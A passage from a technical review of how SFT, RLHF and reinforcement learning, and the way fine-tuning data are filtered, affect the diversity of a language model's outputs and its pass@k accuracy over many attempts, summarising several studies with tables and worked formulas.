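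A dominance filter could use these findings by scoring examples on quality and added coverage. On those criteria, the second recipe prompt scores 0.8 for quality and 0.1 for added coverage, while the tax prompt scores 0.6 and 0.9, so neither dominates the other. The filter would have to recalculate coverage after each choice, as QDIT does.

### Narrow answers that still suit new prompts

The main evidence that a model can have narrow outputs without being brittle comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The study compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, in which an SFT model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one. Some models were trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested on news articles. Others were trained to follow instructions and tested on harder ones with several linked steps.

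GPT-4 rated RLHF above SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. In summarisation, however, scores fell by about the same amount for all three methods when the test moved to news articles. RLHF's scores fell much less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions.

Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of summaries. They also trained a second family of models, OPT, in five sizes. The table gives the mean embedding distance among 16 summaries of the same post, and between single summaries of different posts.

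| OPT model | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. It also scored higher than the SFT model on posts of unfamiliar lengths, sentiments and subjects. The diversity of a model's outputs for a single prompt is therefore a separate property from its robustness to new inputs.

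Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A reward model trained on similar preference data scored the OPT summaries, and this may have favoured RLHF. In the main experiment, RLHF's advantage on news articles depends on GPT-4's judgement. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while people preferred each 30% of the time. On instructions, where RLHF coped best with unfamiliar prompts, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. However, they suspected their measures were unsuited to long answers.

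They also found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model made summaries less diverse. The formula for the best RLHF solution suggests the opposite, so it may be a poor guide to what real training does.

Later work, including the Olmo 3 study, supports the finding that preference tuning reduces diversity, but there is less support for the claim that SFT adapts poorly to new inputs. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the problem to training with the same fixed instructions. With more varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that SFT makes very few errors on new problems if every solution method they require is common enough in the training data, a guarantee that would no longer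 hold if a filter removed one of those methods.

### Many attempts at one problem

Another test of brittleness is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If the probability of success on one attempt is p, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over all problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time. After tuning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

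| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The tuned model is better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it from the third attempt on.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers with their base models. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the Minerva maths problems than its tuned version. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones.

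Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's performance on the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, though with so many attempts it could have reached some right numbers by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind both models' correct answers to the hardest problems they had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these and had at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The tuned model had also solved 25, with valid arguments for 23.

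How a trained model compares with its base version depends on how many attempts each gets. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions at up to 16 attempts, but that may be too few for the base models to catch up. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead was already shrinking within that range.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem. During training, it learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

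The paper introducing Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) attributes the narrowing to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't expand what the model can solve, but it can still narrow the model's outputs. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. BBG gives the most weight to problems the model has just failed eight times out of eight, less to those it solved one to three times, and none to those it solved more often.

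| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG is slightly less accurate on single attempts but avoids the loss of accuracy over many attempts. The AIME figures correspond to 16, 14 and 19 of 30 problems, so they are imprecise, but BBG also matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on the other two benchmarks. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how developers choose the training problems, rather than being an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

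### How the fine-tuning data affect repeated attempts

Dominance filters act mainly on the data for SFT and preference tuning, so the results on reinforcement learning apply to them only indirectly. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that SFT can raise pass@k. It found that SFT and reinforcement learning both made answers less diverse, but reinforcement learning reduced diversity more and left more problems unsolved after many attempts.

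Too much SFT can have a similar effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three amounts of training and reported single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 and the gain from repeated attempts. Entropy here measures how spread out the model's next-token predictions are.

| SFT | Entropy | 1 attempt | Gain from more attempts | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 | 23.4% |
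| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 | 27.0% |

The overtrained model is slightly better when given one attempt but clearly worse when given many. ParetoHqD trains on each of its 100 examples 16 times, so its models could have the same weakness, which a test that samples only one answer per prompt would not detect.

The most direct evidence on data selection comes from *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026). It selected two equal-sized training sets from one pool of correct puzzle solutions. One set contained solutions with very different sequences of reasoning steps, and the other contained solutions that closely resembled each other. Each copy of Olmo 3 7B went through SFT on one of these sets and then the same reinforcement learning.

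On kinds of puzzle that were absent from the SFT data, the model trained on diverse solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the model trained on similar ones. Across all the puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other solved. The kinds absent from the SFT data were not completely new to either model, because the reinforcement learning included them. The set of similar solutions was also deliberately narrow, so an ordinary filter would probably do less harm. But selecting diverse solutions also beat random selection on average on three public datasets. On a set of maths benchmarks, choosing diverse solutions rather than similar ones raised pass@8 by 3.4 to 6.2 points even when a single model had written all the solutions.

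Zhang and colleagues suggest that diverse data help because this kind of reinforcement learning needs both successes and failures on the same problem. If a model makes G attempts at a problem with a success rate of p, the probability of getting both is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half is 50% accurate, but reinforcement learning teaches it nothing because its attempts at any one problem all get the same result. A model that solves each problem half the time is equally accurate, but eight attempts at a problem give mixed results, with both successes and failures, 99% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 maths problems, compared with 30 for the other model. The difference is small, but it fits the explanation.

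Every solution in this experiment was correct, so a dominance filter that also rewarded brevity would keep only the shortest one for each problem and discard the other ways of solving it. The model could then score just as well after SFT but gain less from later reinforcement learning.
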